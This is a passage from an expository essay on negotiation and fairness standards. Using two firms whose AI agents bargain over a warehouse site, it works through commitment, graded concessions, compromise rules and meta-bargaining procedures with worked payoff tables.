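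The researchers found no such link for the G77 and China, and the United States fit imperfectly. Ability-to-pay was its cheapest rule, but only 30% of respondents expected it to strongly support that rule. Lange and colleagues point out that this ranking depends on forecasts of other countries' growth, and that the rule would have cost the United States much more based on GDP figures of the time. The survey also recorded insiders' perceptions of the parties' positions, which may differ from their actual positions. Even so, the pattern for three of the four parties matches what the incentive argument predicts.

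Parties may also choose a fairness standard partly for its effect on the other side. The model in Lange, Löschel and colleagues' *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations* predicts that parties will push for principles that benefit them more than others, especially ones that hurt parties with a lot of bargaining power.

### Whether sincerity matters

The negotiators were not necessarily lying. Lange and colleagues distinguish deliberate use of fairness arguments from a bias that people don't notice in themselves. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review experiments that document such a bias and trace it to the selective way people evaluate information. They find that the bias can itself lead to impasse. Lange and colleagues cite other studies that found relatively little of this bias.

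The survey could not separate the two explanations, but respondents judged their own side more kindly. When asked why the G77 and China backed their preferred rule, 97% of EU respondents said that material self-interest played an important role, compared with 75% of respondents from the G77 and China. When asked about the EU's choice, 52% of EU respondents said the same, compared with 71% of those from the G77 and China.

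Whether B sincerely believes in its standard matters a good deal to how it will respond to a firm agent. If B only professes the standard, it will take X rather than nothing, but if B believes in it, B may walk away, and A will lose the 2 it could have had at Y. B's sincerity matters much less to what yielding encourages. If people's honest opinions tend to favor their own interests, an agent that yields only to honest opinions will still reward self-serving ones.

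A principal that bargains through an agent can also benefit from a sincere belief without holding it. B could train several agents and send the one most firmly committed to the egalitarian standard. That agent would pass any test of sincerity that A's agent could devise, because B made the strategic choice before the negotiation began.

Lange and Schwirplies (2017), in *(Un)fair Delegation*, model a similar choice in climate talks, where a country may select its representatives partly for their views on equity. The countries' delegates may hold similar views of a fair share rather than extreme ones, depending on how far countries can misrepresent their concern for the environment. But the study's survey data from Germany, China and the United States show differences between what citizens considered fair and what people took their countries' positions to be.

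### Sending an agent that cannot concede

If B can choose an agent for its beliefs, A can choose one that is unable to give way. The economist Thomas Schelling made this inability central to his theory of bargaining. When several possible deals are better for both sides than no deal, each side could retreat and still gain, and the other side knows it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argues that the side that visibly gives up its freedom to retreat has the advantage.

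He gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. A simple claim that he won't pay more is not credible. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then bring his total cost above $21,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. An agent can serve the same purpose. If a board has authorized its agent to pay at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months, and the seller knows this, the buyer gets the house for $16,000.

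For the warehouse, A could send an agent with authority to accept only X. If B learns of this before committing itself, B's best reply is to accept X. But under the mandate described earlier, the agent may ask A about any deal worth between 0 and 3, so B can tell it to ask about Y. An AI agent that can reach its principal in seconds is in a weaker bargaining position than Schelling's agent with the absent board. B's managers could also bypass the agents and telephone A's managers. Schelling saw the same weakness in the bet, since the seller could pay the third party to call it off.

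Schelling also explains why negotiators attach their demands to principles. A union can't convincingly refuse to go below a wage of $2.07½, because $2.02¼ would do nearly as well. But it can convincingly refuse to give up profit sharing, or pay that rises with the cost of living, if one of those principles happens to produce $2.07½. By staking the principle on the outcome, the union persuades the employer that it would accept a stalemate rather than discredit the principle. So B may hold stubbornly to its standard even if it adopted it for the sake of the site. In such cases, Schelling advises helping opponents find a concession that fits what they have already said. A's agent might offer B the equal-sacrifice lottery, which B could accept without renouncing its concern for the worse-off side.

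Commitment fails when both sides use it. Schelling imagines bargainers who make binding offers by letter, each of whom may have signed before the other's letter arrives. If both have signed incompatible offers, there is no sale. The two firms would also fail to reach a deal if A's agent could accept only X and B's only Y.

More recent theory gives little reason to expect A to win such a contest. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models two sides who can commit because backing down carries a penalty that depends on what they demanded. As that penalty becomes very high, the model predicts the Kalai solution, which divides the gains over breakdown in a fixed proportion. If the proportion is equal, this is B's standard, and the firms would build at Y.

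Delegation has had mixed results in experiments. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, although the delegate did not serve as a commitment. When responders delegated unobserved, their share fell because their delegates seemed more willing to accept tough offers. A gains nothing from having a firm agent if B assumes that agents give in.

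*Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) tested whether owners would commit their managers to a goal other than maximizing profit. Two firms competed over how much to produce, and each owner could pay its manager for profits alone or add a bonus for sales, which would push the manager to produce more. Theory predicts that owners will offer the bonus. They rarely did, and they were right not to, because managers with different contracts didn't play as the theory predicted.

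Bargaining through agents may also waste more of what is at stake. In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) found substantially more inefficiency when agents bargained than when their principals bargained directly. They suggest this helps explain why bargaining works so well in the laboratory but so often breaks down elsewhere.

### Graded firmness

An agent can refuse to reward a counterpart's self-serving standard without refusing every deal that falls short of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) explains how in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. This is the main answer to the objection that firmness destroys value whenever the other side is firm too.

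His example is a prisoner's dilemma over four rounds. In each round both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Four rounds of cooperation give (12, 12), which the first player considers fair. Four rounds of defection give (8, 8), which serves as the breakdown outcome. The second player offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, which would give (9, 14).

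Accepting would give the first player 9 instead of 8, but Yudkowsky argues that it should refuse. The players in his example can read each other's source code, so a player that would accept (9, 14) will never receive a better offer.

Suppose the second player honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair. Accepting that outcome would also reward the second player for holding a more self-serving standard, because it would get 13 instead of 12. But the first player can safely accept (10, 11), because the second player's different standard then leaves it worse off than if it had agreed to (12, 12). The second player can accept (10, 11) for the same reason, since the first player gets 10, less than the 11 the second player considers fair for it. Each thinks the deal favors the other, neither has encouraged exploitation, and both do better than (8, 8).

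Yudkowsky's principle is that an agent may accept less than it considers fair only if the counterpart also gets less than the agent considers fair. The agent prepares a descending list of deals, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), in which each step is worse for both sides. The counterpart has its own list, which starts from its own idea of fairness. They settle where the lists meet. If the lists end before they meet, there is no deal.

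In the warehouse case, A's list starts at (4, 1) and B's at (2, 2). Two lists that meet are:

| Step | A's agent will accept | B's agent will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 2 | (3, 0.95) | (1.95, 1.4) |
| 3 | (1.9, 0.9) | (1.9, 0.9) |

The firms can reach (1.9, 0.9) with a lottery that picks X a third of the time, Y 28% of the time and no deal otherwise. In the monthly game, they could divide the months in those proportions. With smaller steps, they could settle closer to (2, 1) but not exactly at it. The previous section derived (2, 1) as the limit for agents that follow different equilibria.

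Disagreement leaves A with 1.9, only slightly less than the 2 it would have received by yielding and accepting Y. B loses more from A's refusal, getting 0.9 instead of 2. But B also loses little by refusing to yield, since yielding would have given it 1.

The arrangement is harder to defend by the standard A is upholding. A cares about the total gain, which is 2.8 under the arrangement and would be 4 at Y. If this were the only deal at stake, a sincere utilitarian would give in. Its reason for refusing has to be that firmness leads more counterparts to accept X in other deals.

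### Fair sets

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes Yudkowsky's idea as a procedure. Each player has a fair set, which contains every outcome in which that player doesn't consider itself exploited. This set may include outcomes in which the player exploits someone else. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in every player's fair set.

There might be no such outcome, so the procedure restricts the fair sets. Roughly, each player must have a response that leaves it feeling unexploited, whatever the other players do, and those responses must not change abruptly as the others' behavior shifts. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the fair sets overlap and that the overlap contains a Pareto-optimal outcome.

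In one example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma could get 1 each by always cooperating. Each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each also insists that if its own payoff is below 1.1, the other's must drop below 0.8 by a tenth of the shortfall. The best outcome acceptable to both gives each about 0.77. They still reach a deal, but because both hold the same self-serving standard, they lose nearly a quarter of what they could have had.

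In another example, the first player's only requirement is that the second not do better than it does, and the second considers any outcome fair as long as it cooperates itself. Every outcome in which the second player cooperates then meets both standards, even if that player gets nothing back, and the procedure picks among these outcomes arbitrarily. An agent that always yields is in much the same position as the second player.

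The penalty of 0.1 in the example about matching standards is a matter of choice. Applied to the warehouse, a penalty of k means that A's agent accepts (a, b) only if b ≤ 1 − k(4 − a), and B's agent accepts it only if a ≤ 2 − k(2 − b). The best outcomes that satisfy both are:

| Penalty k | A gets | B gets | Chance of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 42% |
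| 0.2 | 1.71 | 0.54 | 53% |
| above 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Above 0.25, A's agent accepts only X itself out of all the combinations of the two sites and breakdown, so no outcome is acceptable to both agents. The formal guarantee no longer applies, because these fair sets don't meet its condition. A severe penalty for self-serving standards therefore has the same result as simple insistence.

### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

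The descending lists work only if the counterpart will discuss intermediate deals, and B's agent may offer only Y. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested accepting such an offer with a probability just low enough to make insisting on it unprofitable. Suppose each player gets 8 without a deal, one thinks (12, 12) is fair, and the other will agree only to (11, 13). If the first accepts with 80% probability, the second expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, so it gains nothing by holding out. The first expects 10.4, which is less than the 11 it would get by always accepting but more than the 8 it would get by always refusing.

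In general, if the agent considers b* fair for the counterpart, the counterpart's offer would give it b, and breakdown gives it b₀, the probability of acceptance should be just below

(b* − b₀) / (b − b₀).

For the warehouse, that is (1 − 0) / (2 − 0), or 1/2. A's agent accepts Y slightly less than half the time and otherwise walks away. B expects just under 1, slightly less than it would get by agreeing to X. A also expects just under 1, compared with 2 from always accepting Y. So if B will never take X, A loses about 1, half of what it would lose by always refusing Y.

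The gain comes from counterparts that would otherwise pretend they could never accept X. Suppose, as before, that a fifth of counterparts will never accept X, and that the rest would accept it from an agent that insisted. The table gives A's average payoff, assuming counterparts know how A's agent behaves. The graded agent accepts Y just under half the time.

| Share of the rest who would feign egalitarianism to a flexible agent | Agent that insists on X | Graded agent | Flexible agent |
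|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| one eighth | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| half | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| all | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

The graded agent always does better than the one that insists on X, because it gets something from the holdouts. It also does better than the flexible agent when more than an eighth of the other counterparts would take advantage of flexibility.

One weakness of this method is that it works only if the refusal is final. Yudkowsky warns that a worse deal doesn't deter someone who can go elsewhere and get the same offer again. If B can propose Y a second time after a refusal, its chance of getting Y rises to about 75% and its expected payoff to 1.5, so B gains by holding out. Both firms will also want to try again, because a refusal leaves them with nothing.

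The agent also needs to know what the offer is worth to B. If B convinces A's agent that Y is worth only 1.25 to it, the formula lets the agent accept with a probability of almost 80%, and B's true expected payoff is then about 1.6. B can therefore still have an incentive to misstate its payoffs under a policy that removes its incentive to misstate its fairness standard.

Finally, how often A's agent should accept Y depends on what other agents do. One comment under the post points out that a few exploitable agents in a population can give everyone a reason to adopt a more self-serving standard. Suppose B can't tell A's agent from others in the same position, and some of them always yield. The rest must then refuse Y more often to keep pretending unprofitable for B. If 10% always yield, the rest can accept Y at most 44% of the time. If a third always yield, the limit is 25%, and if half do,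 the rest must refuse every time.

### Whether each side should get what the other considers fair

Several commenters disputed whether an agent should impose any penalty. One, identified in the thread only as Stuart, proposed that each side receive what the other thinks is fair for it. In the warehouse case, A would get 2, which B thinks is fair for A, and B would get 1, which A thinks is fair for B. This outcome, the top row of the penalty table, is better for both than any positive penalty. Because neither firm's standard affects its own payoff, neither can gain by misstating its standard.

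The objection is that neither can lose by misstating it. Suppose site Z, worth (0.5, 2.2), were really available, and B professed a standard that selects Z. With no penalty, B would still get 1, but A would fall from 2 to 0.5. B might do this out of spite or by accident, or threaten it to extract a concession. The commenter who raised the problem used the word "pirates" for agents that hurt others whenever they lose nothing by it. Even a small penalty gives them a reason not to. At k = 0.1, B's payoff would fall from 0.79 to 0.63 if it switched its claim from Y to Z.

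Other commenters replied that the two proposals are versions of the same scheme. Stuart's sets the penalty at zero, and agents that choose their penalties well and understand each other's decision procedures will move their penalties toward zero anyway. On this view, a penalty is useful mainly while agents don't trust each other. Most firms' agents don't trust each other when they first meet, so a small positive penalty seems the better choice for A.

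The scheme also gives A a reason to moderate its own standard. Suppose A's agent regarded the coin toss, (3, 1.5), as fair instead of X. If B still claimed Y and the penalty were 0.1, the firms would get (1.94, 1.39) instead of (1.88, 0.79), which is slightly better for A and much better for B. But A would forgo X with counterparts that would have accepted it. Yudkowsky's proposal assumes that each agent already has a sound idea of the fair outcome and leaves open how to find one, so it protects a self-serving standard as well as a reasonable one.

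### When firmness pays

Firmness works by changing what counterparts do, so it can help only if they learn of it before they choose their position. Schelling calls a commitment "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. He lists conditions that help a party commit. A union that negotiates with many employers can say that a concession to one would weaken it with the rest, while an employer that deals only with that union cannot. Two parties that expect to meet again can each cite their reputation with the other. In both cases, the effect disappears unless observers can see the original demand as well as the final terms.

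A firm whose agent closes hundreds of similar deals meets these conditions better than a firm looking for one warehouse. A loses 2 by refusing Y outright and gains 2 whenever a later counterpart accepts X instead of insisting on Y, so refusing is worthwhile if it changes the behavior of more than one later counterpart on average. If A instead accepts Y at random half the time, it loses only about 1 on average, so changing one counterpart's behavior for every two such encounters is enough. But this policy is harder to observe, because an outsider who sees A's agent accept Y can't tell whether the draw required it or the agent gave in. A would have to publish the rule and let others verify the draws.

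Repeated firmness can also change counterparts for the worse, particularly if they are people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* reports an experiment in which human participants consistently proposed fair trades although nothing rewarded them for it. The paper suggests that they may have assumed they were dealing with other people who valued fairness, and warns that repeated dealings with highly extractive agents could undermine such norms altogether. An agent that demands its principal's best site from everyone may teach people to open with demands of their own. A graded agent runs less of this risk, provided its counterparts can recognize its starting standard as fair.

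Firmness can be justified in a single deal if B can inspect A's agent in advance, as Yudkowsky's players can, because B then chooses its claim knowing how the agent will respond. Published instructions are a weaker substitute, because B has to trust that the agent will follow them and that A won't change them when the talks stall.

If B has already made its final offer, will not deal with A again, and will tell nobody what happened, A has nothing to gain from refusing. A would lose 2 by rejecting Y, or about 1 on average by accepting it only half the time, and neither would deter anyone.

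## The case for a compromise between the two standards

A coin toss between the sites, worth 3 to A and 1.5 to B on average, is the simplest compromise between yielding and insisting. It ranks second under both firms' standards. By A's standard, which is total gain, X scores 5, the toss 4.5 and Y 4. By B's, which is the gain of the worse-off side, Y scores 2, the toss 1.5 and X 1.

### Why a moderate claim can be the stronger one

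A's agent also has a selfish reason to propose the toss. The economist John Harsanyi explained concessions by comparing the risks that two bargainers would run for their claims. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, build on his account. A side's risk limit is the highest probability of breakdown it would accept in pursuing its own claim when it could accept the other side's claim instead:

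risk limit = 1 − (payoff from the other side's claim) / (payoff from its own claim).

The side with the lower limit concedes. If A claims X and B claims Y, A's limit is 1 − 2/4 and B's is 1 − 1/2. Both are 50%, so neither side has a reason to concede first.

If A claims the coin toss instead, A's limit falls to 1 − 2/3, or 33%, because A has less to win. But B's limit falls further, to 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, because B now loses less by conceding, so B gives way. Likewise, if B claims the toss while A insists on X, A has the lower limit and gives way. The party whose claim has the smaller product of gains always has the lower limit, and no claim has a larger product than the toss.

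The argument depends on each side knowing the other's payoffs and caring only about its own. It does not work against a counterpart that has already bound itself to Y or would rather lose the deal than give up its principle.

### What the firms can split

People who propose a compromise may mean different things by it. The firms could split the difference between the payoffs that the two standards recommend, choose one standard at random with agreed odds, combine both in a weighted standard, or apply each to different issues and periods.

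Splitting the payoffs means aiming for the point halfway between (4, 1) and (2, 2), which the firms reach on average by tossing a coin to choose between the sites.

The firms could instead toss a coin to decide whose standard to apply. With the original payoffs, this gives the same lottery as a toss between the sites. But suppose the late survey reduces A's payoff from site Y to 0.8, and the firms apply their standards only to the two sites themselves. Site X is then best under both standards, so a toss between standards always gives X, while a toss between sites still gives Y half the time.

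A mixed standard scores each outcome by both measures and adds the scores. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, mentions a family of such mixtures, the Generalized Gini rules. Give the total gain a weight of w and the smaller gain a weight of 1 − w. A lottery that picks X with probability p then scores

w(4 + p) + (1 − w)(2 − p).

As p increases, the score changes at a constant rate of 2w − 1. The best choice is therefore X for certain if w is above one half and Y for certain if w is below one half. At exactly one half, all lotteries score the same. So two agents could sincerely agree to blend their standards and still end up with one firm's favorite site.

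Dividing the issues can waste an opportunity. Suppose the firms must also choose a depot for returned goods, with the payoffs reversed so that one depot gives (1, 4) and the other (2, 2). Under A's standard they would choose the first depot, which favors B, and under B's standard they would choose the second.

| Who decides | Warehouse | Depot | Combined payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's standard decides both | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | (5, 5) |
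| B's standard decides both | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (4, 4) |
| A's decides the warehouse, B's the depot | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (6, 3) |
| B's decides the warehouse, A's the depot | (2, 2) | (1, 4) | (3, 6) |

If the firms judge the two decisions as a package, both standards give (5, 5), so no compromise is needed. An agent that expects a second decision should therefore try to combine it with the first before offering to divide up the issues.

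Dividing the periods works in the monthly version of the game, where alternating between X and Y gives average payoffs of (3, 1.5) without a lottery. The order matters if the arrangement might not last. If the firms plan a year at X and then a year at Y, but there is a 30% chance that they part after the first, A can expect about 3.2 per shared year and B about 1.4. A would also have a reason to leave after the first year.

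### When the midpoint wastes something

In the warehouse case, the Pareto-optimal outcomes lie on a straight line between X and Y, so any average of the two is also Pareto-optimal. This isn't true when the frontier curves. In an example from Kıbrıs, a country negotiating to join the European Union must agree with the EU on a tariff t between 0 and 100%. In one scenario, the EU's payoff is 1 − t and the candidate country's is √t. The square root makes the candidate averse to risk, so it would rather have a fixed tariff than a gamble with the same average.

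The greatest total gain comes at a tariff of 25%, which gives the EU 0.75 and the candidate 0.5. The egalitarian tariff is 38.2%, which gives each about 0.62. The equal splits now give different results:

| What the sides split equally | Tariff | EU's payoff | Candidate's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two tariffs | 31.6% | 0.684 | 0.562 |
| The chance of each standard | 25% or 38.2% | 0.684 on average | 0.559 on average |
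| The weights in a mixed standard | 38.2% | 0.618 | 0.618 |

The toss lies slightly inside the frontier, because a fixed tariff of 31.6% is worth as much to the EU as the toss and a little more to the candidate. The loss is small because the two tariffs are close together. By contrast, a toss between no tariff and a 100% tariff would give each side 0.5, while a fixed 50% tariff would give the EU 0.5 and the candidate 0.71.

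The mixed standard with equal weights gives the egalitarian tariff. The tariff moves toward the utilitarian one only when the weight on the total exceeds about 81%, so equal weights do not give the two standards equal influence.

Averaging the terms avoids the waste in this case, but the midpoint between two proposals may favor one side. *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) gives an example in which two sides choose a point on a line from 0 to 1. The first side likes 0.1 best and the second likes 0.5 best, but the second loses twice as much from a move to the left of its favorite as from an equal move to the right. For the first side, the points on 30% of the line are better than the midpoint, 0.3. For the second side, the points on 60% of the line are better.

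Echenique and Núñez propose a common measure for such cases. They score an outcome for each side by the share of all possible outcomes that the side likes no better, and they define the compromise as the outcome whose lower score is highest. On the line, the compromise is 0.375, where each side would prefer 37.5% of the alternatives. In the warehouse case, with the possible outcomes spread evenly from Y for certain to X for certain, the compromise is the coin toss.

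The yardstick does not require comparing the firms' profits, so B could not change the answer by tripling its profit figures. But someone must decide how much weight each possible outcome gets, and Echenique and Núñez show that a suitable choice of weights can make any Pareto-optimal outcome the compromise, provided it is neither side's favorite.

### The ethics of meeting halfway

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has a moral reason to compromise, apart from wanting a deal. Benjamin (1990), in *Splitting the Difference*, calls compromise "both indispensable and dangerous to civilized life". The moral case for compromise appeals to respect for reasonable disagreement. A and B each hold a defensible view of fairness, they must settle on one site, and neither has shown the other to be wrong. Giving each view the same influence treats both firms as parties whose judgment counts. Benjamin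 also asks whether people can compromise without losing their integrity. A's agent might do so by accepting the toss as a fair way to settle the dispute, while still holding that X is the fair site.

The philosopher Simon May argues that moral compromise has only pragmatic grounds. If A is right that the greatest total gain is fair, B's disagreement does not make the coin toss any fairer. A may still have good pragmatic reasons to accept the toss, such as saving the deal or keeping B's goodwill.

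The two views give different advice when A has the power to impose X. A's pragmatic reasons for accepting the toss would then mostly disappear, but a duty to respect B's view would remain. An agent in a weak position would accept the toss on either view. Wendt (2016), in *Compromise, Peace and Public Justification*, treats peace and public justification as second-level values, which leaves room for a position between the two views. A firm could value terms that both sides can accept without thinking that they match its own idea of fairness.

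Any doubt A has about its own standard is also a weaker reason for the toss than it appears. If A's agent weighted the two standards by its confidence in each, it would be using the mixed standard described above, and it would choose X or Y without a toss unless its confidence were evenly divided. The moral argument for the toss therefore has to rest on what the firms owe each other.

The argument for compromise does not apply to some deals. Margalit (2006) describes the Munich agreement of 1938 as the emblem of a rotten compromise, one "that one should not sign come what may". He says the word "appeasement" came to mean surrendering to a bully because he is a bully. He also warns that a traumatic experience is a poor guide, since people overreact to a present event as if it were the past one. A counterpart that holds firmly to an egalitarian view about a warehouse is not a bully, and agreeing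 to either site would not be a rotten compromise.

### The reward for extreme openings

If both sides know that they will settle halfway, each gains by opening with a more extreme demand. Suppose A's agent sincerely regards the coin toss as fair and says so, while B claims to hold the egalitarian standard and asks for Y. The halfway lottery then picks X a quarter of the time and gives A 2.5 and B 1.75. If A had opened with X instead, the halfway point would have been the coin toss, which gives A 3.

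B can do better still if more options are available, such as site Z, worth (0.5, 2.2). If B professes a standard that selects Z and A opens with X, the midpoint is (2.25, 1.6). Compared with the original toss, B gains 0.1 and A loses 0.75. The midpoint is also wasteful, because a lottery between X and Y that picks X one time in eight would give A the same 2.25 and B about 1.9. A's agent can avoid this loss by considering only impartial standards, which rule out Z.

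Judged by Yudkowsky's rule for graded concessions, the original toss has the same problem. B receives 1.5, more than the 1 that A considers fair, so B still gains by claiming to hold its standard, though half as much as if A had yielded.

The moderate side loses under a midpoint rule because the rule averages the two claims regardless of how reasonable they are. It had the advantage in the comparison of risk limits because that method puts pressure on whichever side has more to lose by refusing.

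Echenique and Núñez designed a procedure, the multimatum, that penalizes a greedy opening. The first side offers a set of possible outcomes. The second side may pick any outcome from that set, or reject it and offer a different set that is at least as large. If the second side rejects the offer, the first side must pick from the new set.

If A's agent starts by offering only the lotteries between X and Y that pick X at least 90% of the time, it has offered a tenth of the range. B's agent can reply with the tenth at the other end, where lotteries pick X at most 10% of the time, and the best of these is worth 2.2 to A. If A's agent instead offers every lottery that picks X at least half the time, B's agent can take the even coin toss or reply with the other half of the range, from which A's agent will pick the even toss. A gets 3 either way, and no opening offer secures more against a counterpart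 that replies well.

Echenique and Núñez prove that, in a broad class of problems, every equilibrium of this procedure leads to their compromise. An arbitrator can run the procedure without knowing what either side wants, but must choose how to measure the size of a set, and that choice can decide the outcome.

### Proposing whole standards

In meta-bargaining, each side proposes an entire bargaining solution instead of the claims about outcomes used in the procedures so far. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit the economist Eric van Damme with being the first to model bargainers who bring different notions of fairness to the same problem.

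*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) describes a procedure in which each side must choose a solution that meets three of Nash's conditions: it leaves no gains unused, treats sides in interchangeable positions equally, and does not depend on the units in which payoffs are measured. The solution must also be risk-sensitive, meaning that a side does not lose when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both qualify.

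1. Each side names a solution and claims the payoff that this solution gives it.
2. If the claims are compatible, each side gets what it claimed.
3. If they conflict, the procedure removes every outcome that would give either side more than it has just claimed.
4. Both solutions apply again to the outcomes that remain, and the sides make new claims.

In an example of the procedure, both players get zero if talks break down, and the Pareto-optimal outcomes lie on the line y = 1 − x/2, where x is player 1's payoff, from 0 to 1, and y is player 2's. Player 1 proposes the Nash solution, which maximizes x(1 − x/2) and gives (1, 0.5). Player 2 proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which makes the payoffs equal, at (2/3, 2/3), because each player's best possible payoff is 1. Player 1 therefore claims 1 and player 2 claims 2/3, which they cannot both have.

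The procedure now caps player 1 at 1, which changes nothing, and player 2 at 2/3, which lowers player 2's best possible payoff. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of their best possible payoff, so it now requires x/1 = y/(2/3). The point on the line that satisfies this is (6/7, 4/7). Player 2's new claim is 4/7, which becomes its next cap.

| Round | Player 1's claim (Nash) | Player 2's claim (Kalai-Smorodinsky) |
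|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| 2 | 1 | 4/7 ≈ 0.571 |
| 3 | 1 | 8/15 ≈ 0.533 |
| 4 | 1 | 16/31 ≈ 0.516 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.5 |

Player 2 ends with exactly what the Nash solution would have given it. Player 1's claim never changes, because removing options that were not chosen does not change the Nash solution. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lacks this property, and each round's cap reduces what Player 2 can justify claiming in the next round.

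*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* proves that, within the class, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem. If both sides propose it, neither can gain by proposing another member of the class, though in a particular problem a side may lose nothing by deviating. In the worked case, for example, Player 2 gets 0.5 whichever of the two solutions it proposes.

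### Repairs and rival procedures

Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, points out that the procedure does not always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, so it can waste part of the gains, and gives a modified version that keeps van Damme's conclusions. Swapping the proposals in the worked case produces such waste. If player 1 names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and player 2 names the Nash solution, each proposes a solution that favors the other, and they claim 2/3 and 1/2. The claims are compatible, so the players get (2/3, 1/2), although player 2 could have had 2/3 without reducing player 1's payoff.

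*A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) removes the restriction to a class of bargaining solutions. Any number of sides may take part, each may propose any solution, and the procedure again supports the Nash solution.

Other procedures support other standards. According to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003), the economist Y. Chun altered van Damme's procedure so that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the optimal proposal. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* alters Chun's procedure, and in one version only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium in every problem. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn find a similar dependence on the procedure in their model, where the sides make claims and may later revise them.

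| Procedure | Solution it supports |
|---|---|
| Van Damme's | Nash |
| Trockel's | Nash |
| Chun's | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
| One modification of Chun's | Egalitarian |
| Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn's, with no revision of claims | Nash |
| Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn's, with unlimited revision | Kalai-Smorodinsky |

Each theorem takes its procedure as given. B's agent knows the table, so it would ask for the modification of Chun's procedure that supports its own standard, and A's agent would refuse. Their disagreement about fairness would shift from the standard to the method for choosing one.

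### Trying the procedures on the warehouse

Van Damme's class excludes both standards in the running example because, as Kıbrıs notes, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules depend on the units of payoff. If the firms try the procedure anyway, A claims 4 and B claims 2. Those are the most each firm could get from any deal, so the caps remove nothing and the agents repeat the same claims forever.

Suppose A's agent switches to the Nash solution, as the theorem might seem to support, and claims 3. The procedure removes the outcomes that give A more than 3, but Y remains and B's standard still selects it, so B claims 2 again. The claims are still incompatible, and A has only given up its chance of getting more than 3. An agent cannot rely on the theorem when its counterpart's standard is outside the class.

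In *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, Anbarci and Yi (1992) start instead from the breakdown payoffs. Their Minimal Agreement Procedure raises these payoffs step by step until they reach the Pareto frontier. One simple way to do this is to guarantee each side the smaller of the two payoffs that the rival standards give it, which for the warehouse is 2 for A and 1 for B. The firms then apply both standards again, measuring gains from these guaranteed payoffs.

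A's standard still picks X. B's standard now picks the lottery that equalizes A's gain over its guarantee of 2 and B's gain over its guarantee of 1. That lottery is worth 2.67 to A and 1.67 to B. A's guarantee then rises to 2.67, while B's stays at 1 because X gives B only 1. In the next round, B's standard picks a lottery worth 3.11 to A and 1.44 to B, and the process continues until B's standard reaches X.

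A wins outright, even though the procedure looks evenhanded. The total gain does not depend on where the floor lies, but B's standard counts gains above the floor, so every guarantee to A counts against B. B's agent would have to work through the rounds before agreeing to such a procedure, and would then have good reason to refuse.

Two firms might find it easier to agree on a rule before either knows which position it will occupy, but even then they might not choose a compromise. If each expected to be in A's position half the time and in B's the other half, always using X would give each an average of 2.5 per deal, compared with 2.25 from the coin toss and 2 from always using Y. The case for the toss is stronger when the roles are fixed, as when they depend on where each firm's customers live.

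A's mandate also affects whether its agent can compromise. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn note that a principal may restrict how far its negotiator can revise a claim, and in their model a negotiator gains from having fewer restrictions. This differs from Schelling's example, where more restrictions helped the buyer because the seller had to respond to a commitment already in place. In Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn's model, a side that leaves the other enough room to accept a compromise can impose it with a smaller threat of breakdown. A principal that wants the coin toss should therefore give its agent room to move from X.

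## What breakdown costs and how the loss can be reduced

Suppose A's agent has one message left to send, and B's reply will end the talks. As before, insisting on site X is better for A than accepting a sure 2 at site Y only if the chance that B gives way is above 1/2. Offering the coin toss gives A 3 on average if B accepts, so it is better than yielding only if the chance that B accepts is above 2/3. This threshold is higher because A has less to win from the toss than from the full demand, but B is also more likely to accept the toss.

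B faces the same two thresholds, because it too gets half as much by conceding as by winning. Each agent could therefore estimate a 60% chance that the other will give way, and decide to insist. Both decisions would be sensible given those estimates, but the firms would get nothing.

These figures assume that every offer is final and that breakdown is worth zero. In general, if A can expect v after B refuses, insisting on X beats yielding when B gives way with probability above (2 − v) / (4 − v), and the toss beats yielding when B accepts with probability above (2 − v) / (3 − v).

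| A's situation after a refusal | v | Insist on X above | Offer the toss above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A also loses other business with B worth 6 | −6 | 80% | 89% |
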